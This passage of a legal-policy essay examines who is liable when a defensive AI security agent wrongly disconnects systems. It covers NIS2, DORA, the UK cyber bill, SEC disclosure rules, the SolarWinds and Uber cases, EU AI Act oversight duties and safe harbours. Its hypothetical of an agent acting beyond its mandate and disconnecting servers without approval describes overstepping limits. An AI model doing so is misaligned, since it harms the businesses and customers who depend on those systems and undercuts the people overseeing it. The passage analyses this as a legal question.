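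Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires a company's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold people on that body liable if the company breaches its security duties under Article 21. Those duties include handling incidents, keeping the business running and managing suppliers, in proportion to the risk. A single mistaken containment action is not automatically a breach, because even proportionate measures sometimes fail. But a board would find it hard to defend its oversight if it had never asked what its AI agent could disconnect.

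The directive does not specify whom board members are liable to. Germany's law, in force since December 2025, makes them liable to their own company under the usual rules of company law, so the wheelchair maker could not sue them under that law. Regulators can fine a company such as the manufacturer up to €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, and a large hospital up to €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher in each case. If earlier orders fail, the authorities can also seek to have the hospital's chief executive temporarily banned from acting as a manager.

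A wrongful containment can itself be a reportable incident. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an incident does not require an attacker. If the resulting outage is serious enough, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later.

Banks, insurers and most other financial companies instead follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for the company's IT risks. Its members must set clear roles, approve response and recovery plans and review how the company uses outside suppliers. Regulators can penalise individual members if national law makes them responsible for a breach. A bank that hires a SOC remains fully responsible to its regulator, regardless of the compensation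 terms in their contract.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. Compliance Hub (2026) expects most of it to take effect only around 2028, after further regulations and a consultation. Until then, the 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations apply, mainly to essential services such as energy and health and to some digital services.

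The bill would extend regulation to data centres, managed service providers and designated critical suppliers, according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. The hired SOC would probably be covered as a managed service provider even if the manufacturer were not. After a significant incident, the SOC would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours, submit a full report within 72 hours, and tell customers who were probably affected. NIS2 allows a month for the full report, according to Computer Weekly. An investigation into why an agent acted may well take longer than three days, so the SOC's report might have to leave the cause open.

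Parliament has debated personal liability throughout the bill's passage. In February, MPs voted against making boards legally responsible for cyber resilience (Hinks, *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation*, 2026). Peers then proposed penalties for senior executives whose consent or neglect contributed to a company's breach. Their proposal covers chief executives, directors, managers and "other similar" senior executives, which might include a head of security (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

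SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that the government opposed the idea in September. It pointed to the bill's fines on companies, of up to £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, and to later regulations on board governance. A penalty on either a company or its executives would go to the state, not to the wheelchair maker.

On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist capability to respond to major accidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will have to settle whether a defensive agent's mistake counts as such an incident.

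Ordinary company law applies in the meantime. British directors owe their company reasonable care, skill and diligence, and shareholders need a court's permission to sue on its behalf. Many large US companies are registered in Delaware, where shareholders who accuse directors of poor oversight must show bad faith. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds because the shareholders had not shown bad faith, although the directors' oversight of cyber risk had been poor.

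### SolarWinds, Uber and the head of security

The head of security, often called the chief information security officer (CISO), has reason to worry about two American cases. Both concern what people disclosed about security more than how they ran it.

Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 require a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably. Each year it must also describe how its board and managers oversee cyber risk.

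The rules define an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers the company's systems or data, and the SEC says this can include accidents. An action that exceeds the agent's mandate would seem to fit. It is less clear whether a disconnection is "unauthorized" if it was a mistake but within the mandate, though a serious outage may still need disclosure under other rules.

In December 2020 SolarWinds discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its software. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case. The judge rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls also covered cybersecurity controls in general, but allowed a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's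 website. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims.

The case therefore never went to trial. The SEC said that it withdrew at its own discretion and that the withdrawal did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. The 2024 decision still suggests that a security chief can face a fraud claim for describing controls that the company does not have. If the manufacturer promises on its website that a person approves every shutdown, but its agent disconnects servers without approval, the promise creates a greater legal risk than the mandate.

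In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony. Hackers had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers in 2016, while the commission was investigating Uber's security. Uber paid them $100,000 through a bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

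The jury convicted Sullivan of covering up the breach, not of letting the hackers in. The case is strong evidence that a CISO risks prosecution for hiding a misjudgement, but only weak evidence that an honest misjudgement carries the same risk. If the manufacturer's head of security learned that the agent had caused the outage but told a regulator that a disk had failed, the lie would carry far more legal risk than the original decision to let the agent act.

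Outsiders are less likely to sue the night analyst, because courts in Britain and the United States generally make employers pay for employees' negligence at work. A claimant would sue the company, which has the money and the insurance. The analyst could still lose the job. In Britain an employer can in theory recover its loss from a careless employee, but seldom tries. German law protects employees from such claims if they were only slightly careless.

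### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

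Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. They must normally keep its logs for at least six months. An analyst who cannot refuse a request or switch the agent off would lack the authority this article requires.

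Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, but its general requirements allow an agent to act alone if a trained person can intervene. A company can therefore comply by using human-on-the-loop or human-in-command oversight, if the people overseeing the system have real power to stop it.

Most defensive agents probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The Act lists AI "safety components" in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Under Recital 55, in the Act's introduction, components for use "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

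A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this one does not create a general exemption for security software. The word "solely" also narrows its scope. An agent that only isolates infected office laptops at a water company fits the description. If the agent also closes valves when it detects possible tampering, it protects people's safety as well as the network, so the recital would probably not exclude it.

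The recital covers only one of the ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The Act separately lists AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. An agent that scores employees as possible insider threats and suspends their accounts could be high-risk under that entry, even though its purpose is security.

The high-risk rules will also apply later than planned. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

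If Article 14 does not apply to an agent, any duty on its user to oversee it must come from elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists NIS2, DORA, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, among the overlapping laws that may apply. NIS2 and DORA require companies to manage risk, but do not specify when a person must approve a containment step. Data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on individuals. It might help an employee locked out by an agent for a month, but would rarely help one locked out for an hour.

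The company therefore still mostly decides between an approval gate and a mandate. Injured people also lose a useful argument. If Article 14 applied and the vendor had broken it, a patient might use that breach to have the agent presumed defective under the new product liability rules. Without Article 14, the patient would need to show that the vendor broke another safety rule, or produce direct evidence of a defect. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act may eventually supply such a rule, but they start only in December 2027 and mostly concern protection against attacks.

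### How approval and a mandate change the evidence

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Some American courts use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. L includes harm to other people, whereas the earlier delegation rule counts only the company's own costs. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula.

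Suppose that connecting the agent to the calendar of planned changes would have cost the manufacturer £5,000 a year, and that without the connection there was a 10% chance each year of an outage costing the manufacturer and its customer £2.3 million. The expected loss (P × L) was £230,000 a year, far more than the cost of the connection, so leaving out the calendar looks careless.

The case for a human approver is less clear. Suppose a night approver costs £150,000 a year and would stop 46% of these mistakes, as the analysts in Microsoft's trial did with false alarms. That would save about £106,000 a year, less than the approver costs. A court would also have to count any other errors the approver might catch. But the lack of human approval does not necessarily make a company negligent.

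The form of oversight does change what the records can prove:

| | An analyst approved the action | An executive signed a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| When someone had to foresee the harm | During the incident, from what the screen showed | Beforehand, from tests and earlier errors |
| Evidence that helps the company | The analyst checked the facts and had time to refuse | Tests, limits and reasons for the choice |
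| Evidence that helps the claimant | A six-second review, or a screen that left out the migration | A known error that nobody fixed, or an expired mandate |
| Whose conduct comes under scrutiny | The analyst, and whoever set the workload | The executive and the board |

The analyst's approval can become weaker evidence of the company's care once the claimant's lawyer obtains the whole log. If the analyst approved all 300 requests that night, the log would be evidence that the company had set up a review that could not work. The vendor might argue that the analyst's approval, not its agent, caused the outage. That argument is weak if the vendor could have predicted that a tired reviewer would trust the agent.

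A mandate is a document with a senior person's name on it, which a claimant can use as evidence. If the head of security wrote "3% of isolations are wrong; we accept this", the company cannot claim that the mistake was unforeseeable. But if the mandate also explains why waiting would cause more harm and how the company can reverse each mistake, it supports the argument that the decision was reasonable. An untested mandate would be worse for the company than a careful approval.

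Companies might respond by writing less down. That would be risky under NIS2 and DORA, because regulators can demand evidence of how a company manages its risks. It would also leave the head of security unable to prove that the board had seen the error rate.

Courts may also compare the company's conduct with official guidance. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises the advice to start agents on low-risk tasks, and CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC also recommends making actions attributable to a particular system or user. Such advice is not law, and a company may have good reasons to depart from it, but a claimant would ask to see them.

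### Should careful defenders have a safe harbour?

A legal safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions from a particular kind of liability. Some American states already have one for data breaches. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework. A 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they meet similar conditions.

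These laws protect companies from claims over a breach of their data, but they were not written for harm that a defender causes while containing an attack. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 came closer, because it authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems. Its protection from lawsuits covered monitoring and sharing information, but not damage from those measures.

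Supporters of a safe harbour can argue that the present rules encourage delay. When a company's agent wrongly disconnects a server, everyone can see who caused the outage, but if the company waits and ransomware spreads, it can blame the criminals. A company that is more afraid of claims over wrongful disconnection may require approval for actions that an agent should take at once, even when the delay increases the total harm. A safe harbour would also give companies a reason to test their agents, rehearse reversals and keep logs. Small companies would know what they had to do without paying lawyers to predict what a court would find reasonable.

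The objection to a safe harbour is that somebody still bears the loss. If one had protected the manufacturer, the wheelchair maker would have lost £300,000 despite having no say in how the agent worked. The manufacturer would also have less reason to reduce the remaining risk once it had met the conditions. Those conditions would quickly become outdated, and a list written for agents that isolate one laptop at a time could protect a company whose newer agent rearranges the whole network.

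Contractual liability caps and the rule against claims for purely financial loss already give a good deal of protection to companies that mistakenly act to contain a suspected attack. Companies that wait can also be sued, especially if attackers steal personal data. Fear of liability is therefore probably not the main reason companies hold back from automated defence. Fear of breaking their own systems seems enough to explain it.

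A narrower safe harbour would be easier to justify. It could protect a careful company from regulatory fines and punitive damages for reversible actions on its own network, while still letting injured people claim compensation. Conditions like the seven that Kang and colleagues propose could be a starting point, if an independent body updated them. The company should have to prove that it met them, because it holds the logs and the wheelchair maker does not.
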